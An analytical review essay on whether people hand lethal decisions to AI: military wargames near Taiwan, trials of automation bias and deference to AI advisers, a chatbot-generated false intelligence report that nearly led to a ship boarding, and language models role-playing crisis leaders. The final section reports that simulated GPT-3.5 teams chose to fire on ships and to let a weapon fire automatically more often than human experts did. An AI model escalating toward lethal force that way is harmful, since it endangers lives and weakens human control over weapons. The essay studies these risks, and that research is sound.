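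The teams in the International Crisis Wargame that planned to announce a dead hand come closest to automating to make a threat believable in a simulation, but they may have meant officers rather than machines, and they also feared losing their command links. A crisis game could separate the two motives. Every team would have a vulnerable network and the option of an automatic launch system, but only half would learn that the enemy could confirm whether the system was on. Teams that wanted a believable threat should choose automation more often when the enemy could see it. The enemy's ability to check should matter much less to teams that only wanted to make sure of retaliation.

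## How much freedom do players give AI-enabled weapons, and what changes their minds?

In the one game session whose players' choices are public, every group kept a person in charge of firing. Players might be expected to automate conventional weapons more readily than nuclear ones, since a leader can let a machine defend a few ships without putting the whole country at risk. In a larger experiment with the same basic scenario, teams gave much the same orders whether they read that the weapon was highly accurate or that it often made mistakes. There is less evidence on whether fear of a rival's AI changes players' minds. In one set of games, players who knew little about a rival's AI struck harder with conventional weapons, but nobody asked them whether they would loosen control over their own AI.

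### A carrier group near Taiwan

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame that 214 people from universities, intelligence agencies, the armed forces and government played in 48 teams. Each team acted as the committee of deputies that advises the American president, with roles such as the deputy secretary of defence and the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific. The crisis is set in 2026, nearly three years after the August 2023 date on the Hoover Institution's briefing slides for players.

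The United States has announced a large package of missiles for Taiwan, and China has answered with exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion. An American aircraft carrier and its escorts are near the Taiwan Strait. Boats of China's maritime militia, a force of fishing vessels that works with the navy, keep manoeuvring dangerously close to them. A US destroyer with a mechanical fault tries to return to port, and the militia crowds it. When a helicopter brings extra security personnel, the militia shoots at it with light weapons but hits nobody. The American commander doesn't return fire. The crews are overworked and, according to the briefing, the existing human-operated defences can't respond fast enough to so many threats.

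The commander then asks for permission to use a new AI-enabled system. It links the defences of all the ships in the group, tells friend from foe and decides which targets to fire on first. It can leave the final decision to a human or run by itself, and running by itself makes it 25 to 30 percent more effective in combat because it fires faster. The system has passed all its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. The president wants a recommendation and gives the team three priorities, in order of importance: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis.

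Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied two details about the system. Some teams read that it had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time in testing, and others read 95 to 99 percent. Some read that the crew had basic computer-based training and that only some of its members had hands-on practice. Others read that the crew was well trained and that the system had been evaluated under stress much like the current crisis.

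### The orders a team could give

Each team chose from seven orders. Three of them set out who would control the weapon:

- "Auto-fire", in which the AI chooses the target and fires.
- "Manual firing control", in which the AI chooses the target and a human decides whether to fire.
- Full human control, in which a human makes both decisions.

The other four set out whether and when the ships could fire. A team could let the commander fire at nearby Chinese vessels with any suitable weapon, or have the ships hold fire unless fired upon, until the president approved, or at all costs.

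Only auto-fire delegates the decision to a machine. Under manual control, a person still has to act but may have little basis for overruling the AI's choice of target. Schneider similarly told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, that with AI an officer can easily be more confident in an intelligence assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

Teams could tick as many orders as they liked, so the effect of ticking auto-fire depended on what else they ticked. Combined with "hold fire unless fired upon", it lets the machine respond to an attack but not start one, whereas adding permission to fire at nearby vessels lets the machine start a battle. A count of auto-fire ticks would therefore show how many teams delegated, but not how much freedom they meant to give.

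### Did accuracy or training change the orders?

Lamparth and colleagues found that neither did. An earlier version of *Human vs. Machine*, based on the first 107 players in 21 teams, reported that accuracy seemed to matter, but the evidence was too weak to rule out chance. The result was still not statistically significant with more than twice as many teams. A strong effect would normally become clearer with more teams, so the early result probably reflected chance or a small effect.

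The game could easily have missed a small effect. With about 24 teams at each level of accuracy, it had roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in auto-fire from 10 percent of teams to 44 percent. If high accuracy had changed the minds of one team in ten, the result would probably have looked the same. So the finding is good evidence only against the idea that a better accuracy figure makes most experts let the weapon fire automatically.

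How many teams chose auto-fire in the first place also matters, but Lamparth and colleagues don't report that number. In their comparison with language models, teams simulated by GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, chose auto-fire about 18 percentage points more often than teams simulated by the later GPT-4o, so they must have chosen it in at least about 18 percent of games. Yet the larger study mentions no model that used auto-fire significantly more than the human teams did. If no human team had chosen it, a difference of that size should have been visible, so at least a few of the 48 teams probably did. This inference is indirect and sets no upper limit. Someone could count the teams in the data Lamparth and colleagues have published, which leave out only details that could identify players.

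The only public description of what human teams chose comes from the Vox correspondent Joshua Keating, who in autumn 2025 played a version in which the teams advise China's president instead. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) writes that he played in Washington with congressional staffers and China specialists. As vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, they had to decide whether to let a naval commander switch on a similar system. After a tense discussion they agreed, on condition that a human gave the final order to fire. All the other groups also kept a human in the loop.

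Keating doesn't say how many groups there were. If there were five, all of them would keep a human in the firing decision about one time in twenty even if 45 percent of all such teams would choose auto-fire. The groups also heard the same briefing on the same day, and American experts playing Chinese generals may be more or less cautious than real ones. His account makes it likely that teams usually keep a human in the decision, but it can't show that they nearly always do.

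### Why a better machine might not get more freedom

One possible explanation is that the teams did the arithmetic, or had a rough sense of how it would come out. The crisis involves hundreds of incidents in three days, and most of the boats are harassing the Americans rather than attacking them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 vessels come close and only three really mean to attack. Suppose also that the accuracy figure applies equally to attackers and to everyone else. A system on auto-fire would then do roughly this:

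| Accuracy | Attackers it fires on | Other vessels it fires on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 2 | 59 |
| 95% | 3 | 15 |
| 99% | 3 | 3 |

Even at 99 percent accuracy, half of the vessels the system fires on are not attacking. Each of those mistakes could kill Chinese fishermen in the middle of a confrontation over Taiwan. A team that thought this way would refuse auto-fire at every accuracy level in the briefing, so even the large difference between 80 and 99 percent wouldn't change its order.

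The answer changes in open war. If 270 of the 300 approaching objects are attackers, a 95 percent accurate system fires on about 256 of them and on only one or two harmless ones. This may be why navies let guns such as the Phalanx fire automatically, since very few objects that look like an incoming missile are harmless. Experts who refuse auto-fire against fishing boats might well allow it against a missile salvo, so their caution in this game may have more to do with conditions in the Strait than with AI.

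The accuracy figures were also hard to judge. No team saw both ranges, and the briefing doesn't include how often human crews assess threats correctly. A reader might think "70 to 85 percent" is poor, or better than an exhausted sailor would manage. Keating describes his system's accuracy as both a weakness and a strength. He first attributes his group's hesitation to the system reaching "only 95 percent accuracy", but later writes that the groups kept a human in the loop despite assurances about its reliability.

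Test results may do little to reassure people who doubt that the tests resembled the crisis. A system can score 99 percent in trials and do much worse against militia boats that behave in ways its designers never tried. Better crew training made no measurable difference either, although the same small sample limits that result. Training might have been expected to reassure such people more than a higher score, particularly since one version of the briefing mentioned evaluation in conditions very like the current ones.

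Any caution is more surprising given the president's priorities, which put protecting American lives first and avoiding escalation last. Auto-fire was meant to defend the ships faster, so a team that followed the priorities literally had a decent case for choosing it. The teams that refused may have thought that an accidental battle would endanger far more American lives than a slow response to a few boats, which would be a sensible reading of the instructions. Or they may just have disliked the idea of a machine killing people. The published results can't distinguish these motives, because they include the orders teams chose but not their arguments for them.

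### What an accident does

In the second half of the game, the president has switched on the weapon, whatever the team recommended. After three days, a destroyer connected to the system opens fire on militia boats and causes heavy Chinese casualties. Some teams then learn that China is moving to take control of the air and sea around Taiwan, while others learn that it has condemned the Americans but pulled its boats back from the carrier group. China's behaviour changed what the teams recommended, but nothing they had read about the weapon had done so.

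Keating's group had a similar experience. It insisted on a human in the loop, and a few days later the system malfunctioned and killed American troops. "Not cautious enough, as it turned out," he writes. But in the game that Lamparth and colleagues describe, the accident is scripted and happens whatever the players recommend. If the Chinese version works the same way, the accident is no evidence that a human in the loop fails to prevent misfires. It mainly lets the organisers see how players respond to a misfire.

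Lamparth and colleagues' game can't show whether an accident makes people take authority back from a machine. After the misfire, teams choose among diplomacy, sanctions, military action and other national measures, but they aren't asked about the weapon's settings. Keating writes that the groups in his session kept a human in the loop however dangerous the crisis became. But they had never handed the final order to a machine, so a malfunction gave them no reason to change their minds.

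Teams' general attitudes seem to have been fairly stable. Teams that took aggressive steps in the first half had a 94 percent probability of taking aggressive steps in the second, compared with 65 percent for teams that took de-escalatory steps. But Lamparth and colleagues class both full human control of the weapon and auto-fire as aggressive, because both allow shooting. The figures therefore measure how willing teams were to use force, not how much they trusted the machine.

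### Fear of a faster rival

The briefing for the American teams mentions no Chinese counterpart to their weapon, though a real commander would have to consider one. If the other side's ships can fire within a second of detecting a threat, a crew that needs half a minute may never get to shoot. A government that would otherwise keep a human in the loop may then feel it has to match its rival.

Matching the rival is also dangerous. Keating recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9 percent within minutes, then recovered in less than an hour. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, uses the crash in his book *Army of None* to illustrate how automated forces might set off a "flash war", though the loss of a ship and its crew could not be reversed as the fall in share prices was.

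A rival's automation therefore pulls in both directions. Let *w* be the chance that the rival really attacks, *s* the loss from responding at human speed, *e* the extra chance that one's own machine starts or worsens a clash by mistake, and *L* the loss from such a clash. Automating is worthwhile if

*w·s* > *e·L*

With invented values of *w* = 0.1, *s* = 20, *e* = 0.01 and *L* = 100, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1, so a government should automate. If the rival then automates too, being slow becomes twice as dangerous and the left side rises to 4. But the rival's machine may also respond to a mistake before anyone can apologise. If that raises *e* to 0.05, the right side is 5 and the government should keep its human. If *e* rises only to 0.02, the right side is 2 and the government should still automate. People who expect a race to automate are in effect assuming that a rival's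 machines make slowness more dangerous without making mistakes much more dangerous, and that assumption needs evidence.

Governments may also care about control for its own sake. In a 2019 paper that Keating quotes, Horowitz imagined President Kennedy enforcing the blockade of Cuba in 1962 with ships programmed to fire on any Soviet vessel that tried to pass. He thought militaries in a crisis value few things more than information and "control over decisions", so they would be slow to give up either.

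Fear of an opponent's superior AI could also lead a country to escalate without handing any decisions to machines. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Keating that if the United States became much better than China at using AI, it might win a war over Taiwan so quickly that China would feel pressure to use nuclear weapons right away.

### What players did when they didn't know the rival's AI

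In early 2023, CSIS ran a small randomised trial, described in its paper *Algorithmic Stability*. The trial used two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They made decisions for Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, has a dispute at sea with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS randomly assigned players to one of two groups in separate rooms. Both groups had the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green State's aims. One group also had an intelligence estimate of Purple State's AI capabilities, which were roughly equal to Green State's. The other group knew that Purple State had AI but not how Purple State used it.

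Purple State followed a script that became steadily more violent. In the first round, the players picked three responses from a menu of 24, with six levels of force each for diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. In the second, Purple State fired cruise missiles at bases in Orange State and killed four Green State advisers and about twenty of the ally's troops. The players then chose a military response and a part of Purple State's military network to attack, such as its sensors, communications, decision-making or weapons. In the third round, Purple State struck Green State's satellites, warning radars and airfields and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

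On most measures the two groups did not differ significantly. They used a similar mix of diplomacy, pressure and force in the first round, attacked broadly similar parts of the network, and rated the risk of nuclear escalation about the same. They differed in the third round, when players who didn't know the extent of Purple State's AI chose stronger conventional attacks, and some argued that Green State had to "escalate to de-escalate". Those who knew chose limited strikes and hoped to leave Purple State a way out.

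The differences that were not statistically significant point in the same direction. In the first round, the informed group chose the mildest level of response ten times and the uninformed group four times. The uninformed group chose a middle level 60 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the informed group. CSIS interprets this as an attempt to learn what the rival could do by pushing a little harder. Informed players seem to have trusted Purple State's systems to detect a mild signal. When attacking the network, they favored targeting its decision-making, hoping to slow the crisis and give people time to think. Uninformed players preferred to destroy weapons because they could be sure which capabilities that would remove.

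CSIS takes the lack of a difference in the first round as evidence that AI does not make crises inherently more dangerous, but 29 players are too few to support that conclusion. With 14 or 15 in each group, the games would probably have missed any difference smaller than about one standard deviation, which is a very large effect for changing a few lines of a briefing. The players also talked to each other before choosing, so the evidence may be closer to four group conversations than to 29 independent decisions. The one significant result may be due to chance, because CSIS reports at least six comparisons. Even if there were no real effects, six independent tests would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result.

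The result is still plausible, since people often prepare for the worst when they don't know what they are facing. But the informed players knew that the two sides were about equal, while the others could imagine that Purple State was far ahead. The uninformed players' tougher response might therefore reflect fear of being behind rather than uncertainty itself. CSIS suggests adding groups that face a rival with no AI or with more AI than their own side, which would help distinguish these explanations.

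### Their own weapons stayed in human hands

None of the 29 players had to decide how much freedom to give Green State's own weapons. They chose what to attack and how hard, so the games measured changes in strategy. CSIS writes that no senior leader "is likely to cede all decisionmaking to an algorithm in a crisis", but that is its own judgment, and the options given to players didn't test it. The informed players talked about the crisis as a contest between human leaders advised by machines. This suggests that they didn't think of delegating decisions as a response to Purple State's AI, which is weaker evidence for CSIS's view than if they had considered delegating and refused.

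The players worried more about what Purple State's machines might do by mistake. Both groups wanted more surveillance of the region, but recognized that an automated warning system might mistake the extra aircraft and satellites for preparations to attack. Some also feared that cutting Purple State's communications would leave its AI working from old data and giving its leaders worse advice. CSIS adds that an attack that blinds a rival could trigger a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically. These fears gave the players reasons to avoid attacking certain targets, but no reason to automate.

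CSIS is less worried about warning systems than some of its players were. It argues that because wars are rare, an algorithm that learns from past crises would usually predict no war. This depends on how likely the designers decide an attack must be before the system gives a warning. A government that fears a surprise attack may want a warning even when an attack is unlikely, because missing a real one would be so damaging. The people who supply the data can also bias the predictions toward war, as KGB officers did with the VRYAN program.

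The uninformed players thought both sides would be safer if each understood the other's AI, and they used diplomacy to try to find out more. Shared rules at sea could provide some of that understanding, but the existing ones assume that ships have crews. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that some require precautions a crewless vessel can't take, such as keeping lookouts on duty day and night, and others cover only ships and aircraft with people aboard. Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, worked out possible remedies, from an American statement of new norms to full negotiations with China. Schneider helped him build a tabletop exercise set in 2030 around these remedies.

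## Do people who keep the decision still defer to the machine?

They often do, especially when they are unsure of their own judgement and can't check the machine's. In several experiments, people who disagreed with an adviser switched to its answer in roughly 30 to 70 percent of cases, although the advice was no more accurate than a coin toss. Future army officers switched least often. The players in the Taiwan games who insisted that a human give the final order to fire may therefore have kept less control than they thought.

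### How the human's share of a decision shrinks

Reviewers can lose much of their influence over decisions just because they have too much to review. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps who used the Maven Smart System, software that helps identify targets. They performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand staff during the Iraq war. If the two groups did the same amount of work, each of the twenty was responsible for about a hundred times as much of it as each member of the earlier cell.

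Commanders can also make most of the decision before a reviewer sees a target. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of officers approving targets from Israel's Lavender system within seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike. On that account, the commanders kept their authority and chose how many mistakes to accept, which left the reviewers with less to decide.

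Human review can go wrong in two opposite ways. Automation bias leads reviewers to accept errors they could have caught. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, because it comes from a machine. Suppose a machine chooses between two options and is wrong with a chance of *e*. A reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors but also rejects a share *r* of its correct recommendations. The chance of a wrong final decision is then

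*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*r*

With invented values of *e* = 0.10, *c* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.10, the combined error rate is 14 percent, compared with 10 percent for the machine alone. The reviewer catches half of the machine's errors but adds more by rejecting 10 percent of its correct recommendations, which are far more numerous. If *r* is only 0.02, the combined rate falls to about 7 percent. The formula counts all mistakes equally, but they wouldn't be equally bad in a decision about nuclear launch. A reviewer who blocked some justified launches could still be well worth having if the same caution blocked a false one.

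People tend to scrutinize better machines less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose new software cuts the machine's error rate, *e*, from 10 to 2 percent, and the reviewer relaxes and catches 10 percent of the errors instead of 50. Uncaught machine errors still fall, from 5 percent of decisions to 1.8 percent, but the reviewer now catches errors in only 0.2 percent of decisions, down from 5 percent.

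Automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alarm. These errors could matter a great deal in nuclear early warning, but the experiments described here measure only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

In 2003 the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in its method of telling friend from foe. Human mistakes compounded these failures, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

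The operators trusted a wrong identification, which fits the definition of automation bias. But relying on the automated settings was the organisation's practice. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies with senior commanders, not one operator's psychology. An experiment that tests people one at a time will miss this kind of deference, because no superior has told them what the default is.

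The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias.

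It is not certain why the crew rejected the machine's identification. People who expect an attack may dismiss any evidence against it, and this crew might have ignored a human lookout who reported the same thing. Their decision was algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if they rejected the identification because it came from a machine. Still, the two cases together make a simple rule hard to defend. Always trusting the machine would have saved the airliner, but that is close to the practice that contributed to the Patriot accidents.

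### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people handle this kind of identification in a 2022 survey of about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, South Korea, Japan and Australia. They published the results in a journal in 2024. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy by looking at the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips, and its tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each whether they were right. Then they identified ten more with a time limit.

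In most rounds, participants could change their answer after seeing an adviser's. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still in testing, and gave either a right or a wrong answer. This made eight conditions. In a ninth, the control, participants got no advice and no chance to revise. The researchers assigned the conditions at random, so an extensively tested adviser was no more likely to be right than one still in testing.

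Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI on an index that combines factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. Among people with an AI adviser, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for those with no background, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

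The rise is better supported than the fall. The estimates come from a formula in which the log-odds of switching (the logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching) change with the background index *b* by

1.289*b* − 1.547*b*²

This expression peaks at *b* = 1.289/(2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31, so most were on the rising part of the curve. The figure of 16 percent seems to apply to a perfect score of 1, but the highest actual score was 0.86, for which the formula gives about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no background. The unadjusted averages also fall among people with more background, and they start falling earlier, so the decline is probably real, but it is based on relatively few people.

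Switching also isn't always a sign of bias, because a participant who abandons a wrong answer for a right one has used the adviser well. The curve counts these switches together with those from right to wrong, so it shows who relies on AI more, but only indirectly who relies on it too much.

Many participants may have had little reason to trust their own judgment. On average they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses nothing by following an adviser that might be competent. People switched about one percentage point less often for each extra aircraft they got right in practice.

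The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of time pressure. In the harder rounds, people saw less of the aircraft and had seven seconds instead of ten, and these rounds always came last. People switched three to four percentage points more often in them, but any of the three differences could be the reason.

### Are future officers different?

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They thought officers might rely on machines because they expect to fight at great speed, or might be careful because of their training.

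The cadets turned out to be more careful:

| | Public (702) | Cadets (236) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer, as a share of all rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
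| "Rejected" right AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The paper's text also gives lower switching rates, 11.6 percent for the public and 6.5 percent for cadets, without defining them. These rates probably divide the switches made with one kind of adviser by the rounds played with both kinds. The public's rates of 12.1 percent with AI advisers and 11.1 percent with human ones add up to the 23 percent in the table, but the cadets' rates of 6.5 and 6.1 percent add up to about 13 percent instead of 14. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched roughly 60 percent as often as the public.

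Neither group treated AI very differently from a human analyst, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Much of what looks like automation bias in these experiments may therefore be ordinary willingness to take advice. In the full survey of nine countries, people switched their answers most often when the adviser was a human with extensive testing and training. When the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for an AI than for a human.

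The cadets switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time) than when it was still in testing (4.6 percent). For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. If these percentages were also calculated from too large a total, the true rates are about twice as high, at 17 and 9 percent for the cadets and about 23 percent in both cases for the public.

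Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to rely more on a system with better credentials. But in this experiment the credentials were unrelated to accuracy, so the cadets were also easier to mislead with an assurance about testing. In the small carrier game near Taiwan, a higher accuracy figure made no measurable difference, though those teams were deciding whether a machine could fire, which is a bigger step than taking its advice.

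The measure of algorithm aversion can't support the paper's conclusion that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice, because it seems to count everyone who didn't switch, including people whose first answer was already right. The paper counts the cadets as rejecting correct advice in 44.4 percent of all rounds. Since the AI was right in only about half of the rounds, that would mean they rejected almost nine out of ten correct recommendations. They can't really have done so, because they got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right. In most of the rounds where the AI was right, their first answer probably agreed with it and there was nothing to reject.

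The finding on wrong advice is more reliable. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, and this may understate the real difference. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the public probably gave fewer right first answers.

It is harder to say why the cadets did better. They were clearly better at recognising aircraft, perhaps because they knew the subject or tried harder, and people who can see the answer themselves need advice less. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and the cadets' advantage remained, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The researchers also adjusted for background in AI, which did not predict who followed wrong advice. This is some evidence against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets, but the analysis looked only for a straight-line effect and would have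 missed a curve like the one in the larger survey.

The two surveys were also three years apart. Most of the public answered before chatbots became widely known, whereas by 2025 the cadets had probably seen plenty of AI mistakes that sounded plausible. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task hasn't changed and that most people still know little about AI. Both points are fair, but neither rules out a change in how readily people trust a machine's answer. The public group also came from nine countries, while the cadets were all at an American academy, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. The study shows that these future officers resisted bad advice fairly well, but it can't isolate the effect of their training.

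### A robot's advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers told them to imagine controlling an armed drone and showed them pictures of children and of damage from a drone strike. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they remembered, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

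The robot described itself as fallible, but it couldn't see the pictures at all, and it disagreed with the participant in half of the rounds regardless of who was right. In the first experiment, 135 people, mostly students, reversed their identification in 58 percent of these disagreements. In the second, 423 Americans online did so in 67 percent. Their final decisions about firing followed a similar pattern.

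Doubling the switching rates from the aircraft studies puts them on roughly the same scale. An adviser that is right half the time will disagree with a participant in about half of the rounds, and people almost never change an answer the adviser has just confirmed. So the young members of the public, who switched in 23 percent of all rounds, switched in about 46 percent of disagreements, and the cadets, who switched in 14 percent of all rounds, did so in about 28 percent of disagreements.

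One likely reason for the difference is that participants in the drone task had only their memory to rely on once the symbol had gone, while those in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the picture with a guide. A leader told that missiles are on the way might be in either position, depending on whether there are other sensors to consult.

Deference made people less accurate. In the first experiment, 72 percent of initial identifications were correct, but only 54 percent of final ones were when the robot disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent when it disagreed. The robot disagreed in only half of the rounds, so the loss over the whole task was about half as large, at 9 and 12 percentage points.

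Participants' behaviour was less foolish than it sounds. Let *p* be the chance that a person is right and *r* the chance that the robot is. If there are only two answers and the two disagree, the chance that the robot has the right one is

*r*(1 − *p*) / [*r*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *r*)]

This is more than half whenever *r* is greater than *p*. Someone who is right 72 percent of the time and believes the robot is right 90 percent of the time should expect the robot to be right in 78 percent of their disagreements. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves, and in both experiments those who thought it more intelligent deferred to it more often. Deferring was reasonable given what they believed about the robot, but they had no evidence for that belief.

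They also had little chance to find out how accurate the robot was. Nobody told them which answers were correct, and even a robot that really was 90 percent accurate would have about a one-in-six chance of disagreeing with such a person six or more times in twelve. Leaders would have the same trouble with a system that judges whether a nuclear attack is under way, because there are no past attacks to test it against.

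The robot's appearance hardly mattered. People deferred about equally to a life-sized robot in the room and to its image on a screen. In the second experiment, they reversed 68 percent of their identifications with a humanoid that talked and gestured, and 65 percent with a machine that displayed its answers in a text box. People's initial confidence mattered more. In the first experiment, those who kept their identifications had been 66 percent confident on average before hearing the robot, compared with 49 percent for those who changed them.

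People were harder to persuade when the robot advised killing. The odds of reversing the decision about firing were roughly twice as high for people who had first seen an enemy as for those who had first seen civilians. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to hold back. If leaders are similar, a false recommendation to launch would meet more resistance than a false assurance that all is well. But participants' final decisions still followed the robot in most disagreements. No one in the experiments had military responsibilities or could actually kill anyone. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so a confident stranger might have had the same influence.

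### What officers say about AI

Surveys suggest that American officers are cautious about AI. Kahn and colleagues summarise two by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow. The two were a survey of cadets' views of future war and a conjoint experiment, in which people judge options whose features the researchers vary at random. The military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

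The West Point cadets in the aircraft study also had mixed opinions of AI. They were more likely than the public to find it exciting and see benefits in it, but also more likely to think it dangerous. Kahn and colleagues calculated net agreement with each statement, meaning the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed. Net agreement that AI is more accurate than humans was minus 7 among the cadets and plus 27 among the public.

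Such opinions may not predict behaviour well. In the aircraft study, general attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, even though the two groups differed clearly both in their attitudes and in how often they followed it. The officer in the Army War College game who said "The machine said it was okay" might well have given a cautious answer in a survey.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

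In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026).

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes their account, in which armed personnel were preparing to board and military planes were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. The officials found that a special operations analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) adds that the analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked the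 chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest.

The account comes from four anonymous sources. One of them called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is that person's judgement, and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. But the sources say the operation was about to begin, so several people had already handled the report without catching the mistake.

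The analyst's trust in the chatbot looks like automation bias, if someone with the manifest could have spotted the error. Other research makes such a lapse plausible. Defense One (2026) describes how Wharton researchers found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Defense One also cites a Princeton paper which found that chatbots give users false confidence in their existing beliefs by agreeing with them. The chatbot could have reinforced the analyst's suspicion of the ship in this way, though the published accounts don't mention that the analyst already suspected it.

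The commanders who prepared the operation, by contrast, presumably thought they were relying on a colleague's work, because officials discovered the chatbot's part in the report only at the last moment. Neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion describes this, because both require a person to know that the advice comes from a machine. Participants in the experiments always knew who or what was advising them, but people who receive intelligence from another office may not.

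Human review did work in the end, but extra reviewers help less if they assume that someone before them has already checked the facts. If three people in a row each have an even chance of catching an error, one error in eight gets past all of them. If the second and third make that assumption and each catch only 10 percent of the errors that reach them, about 40 percent get through. The officials who stopped the operation apparently didn't assume the facts had been checked, but they looked only after the planes had taken off.

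## Can language models stand in for human leaders in these games?

Language models have so far been poor substitutes for human leaders. In most games between them, the models start out as heads of government and the choice to delegate isn't included. The results therefore show what a machine does once it has authority, but not when a person would hand that authority over.

Wargames with AI players are attractive because they are quick to run. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, note that AI players can finish hundreds of games in hours, while human players need months to finish dozens. The CIA (2025) has described a tool called Snow Globe that uses language models to automate open-ended wargames, in which players can try almost any move. The results also make news, and a reader could easily take a headline like Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate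 to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* as a forecast of what real leaders would do.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

Lamparth and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They gave the carrier crisis near Taiwan to 48 teams of human experts and to three OpenAI models that are now long out of date, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model played 80 games, writing the whole discussion of a six-person team by itself and then picking the team's orders.

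GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means the model and the experts didn't differ significantly in how often they chose an action. With so few games, a gap of 15 percentage points would often have counted as a match. The count also gives firing on Chinese ships the same weight as gathering intelligence. Despite having the most matches, GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire on the ships and to let the AI weapon fire automatically.

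The differences over the weapon matter most for delegation. All three models were more likely than the experts to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing than the experts to let the weapon pick targets while a human decided whether to fire. A researcher who had used either model in place of the experts would have overestimated how willing experts are to let the weapon pick targets.

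Lamparth and colleagues also ran the simulated games with and without the president's three priorities. Adding them made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels and to choose automatic fire, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. The newer models reacted less, but they also became less likely to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. All the human teams had the priorities, so we don't know whether people would have reacted the same way.

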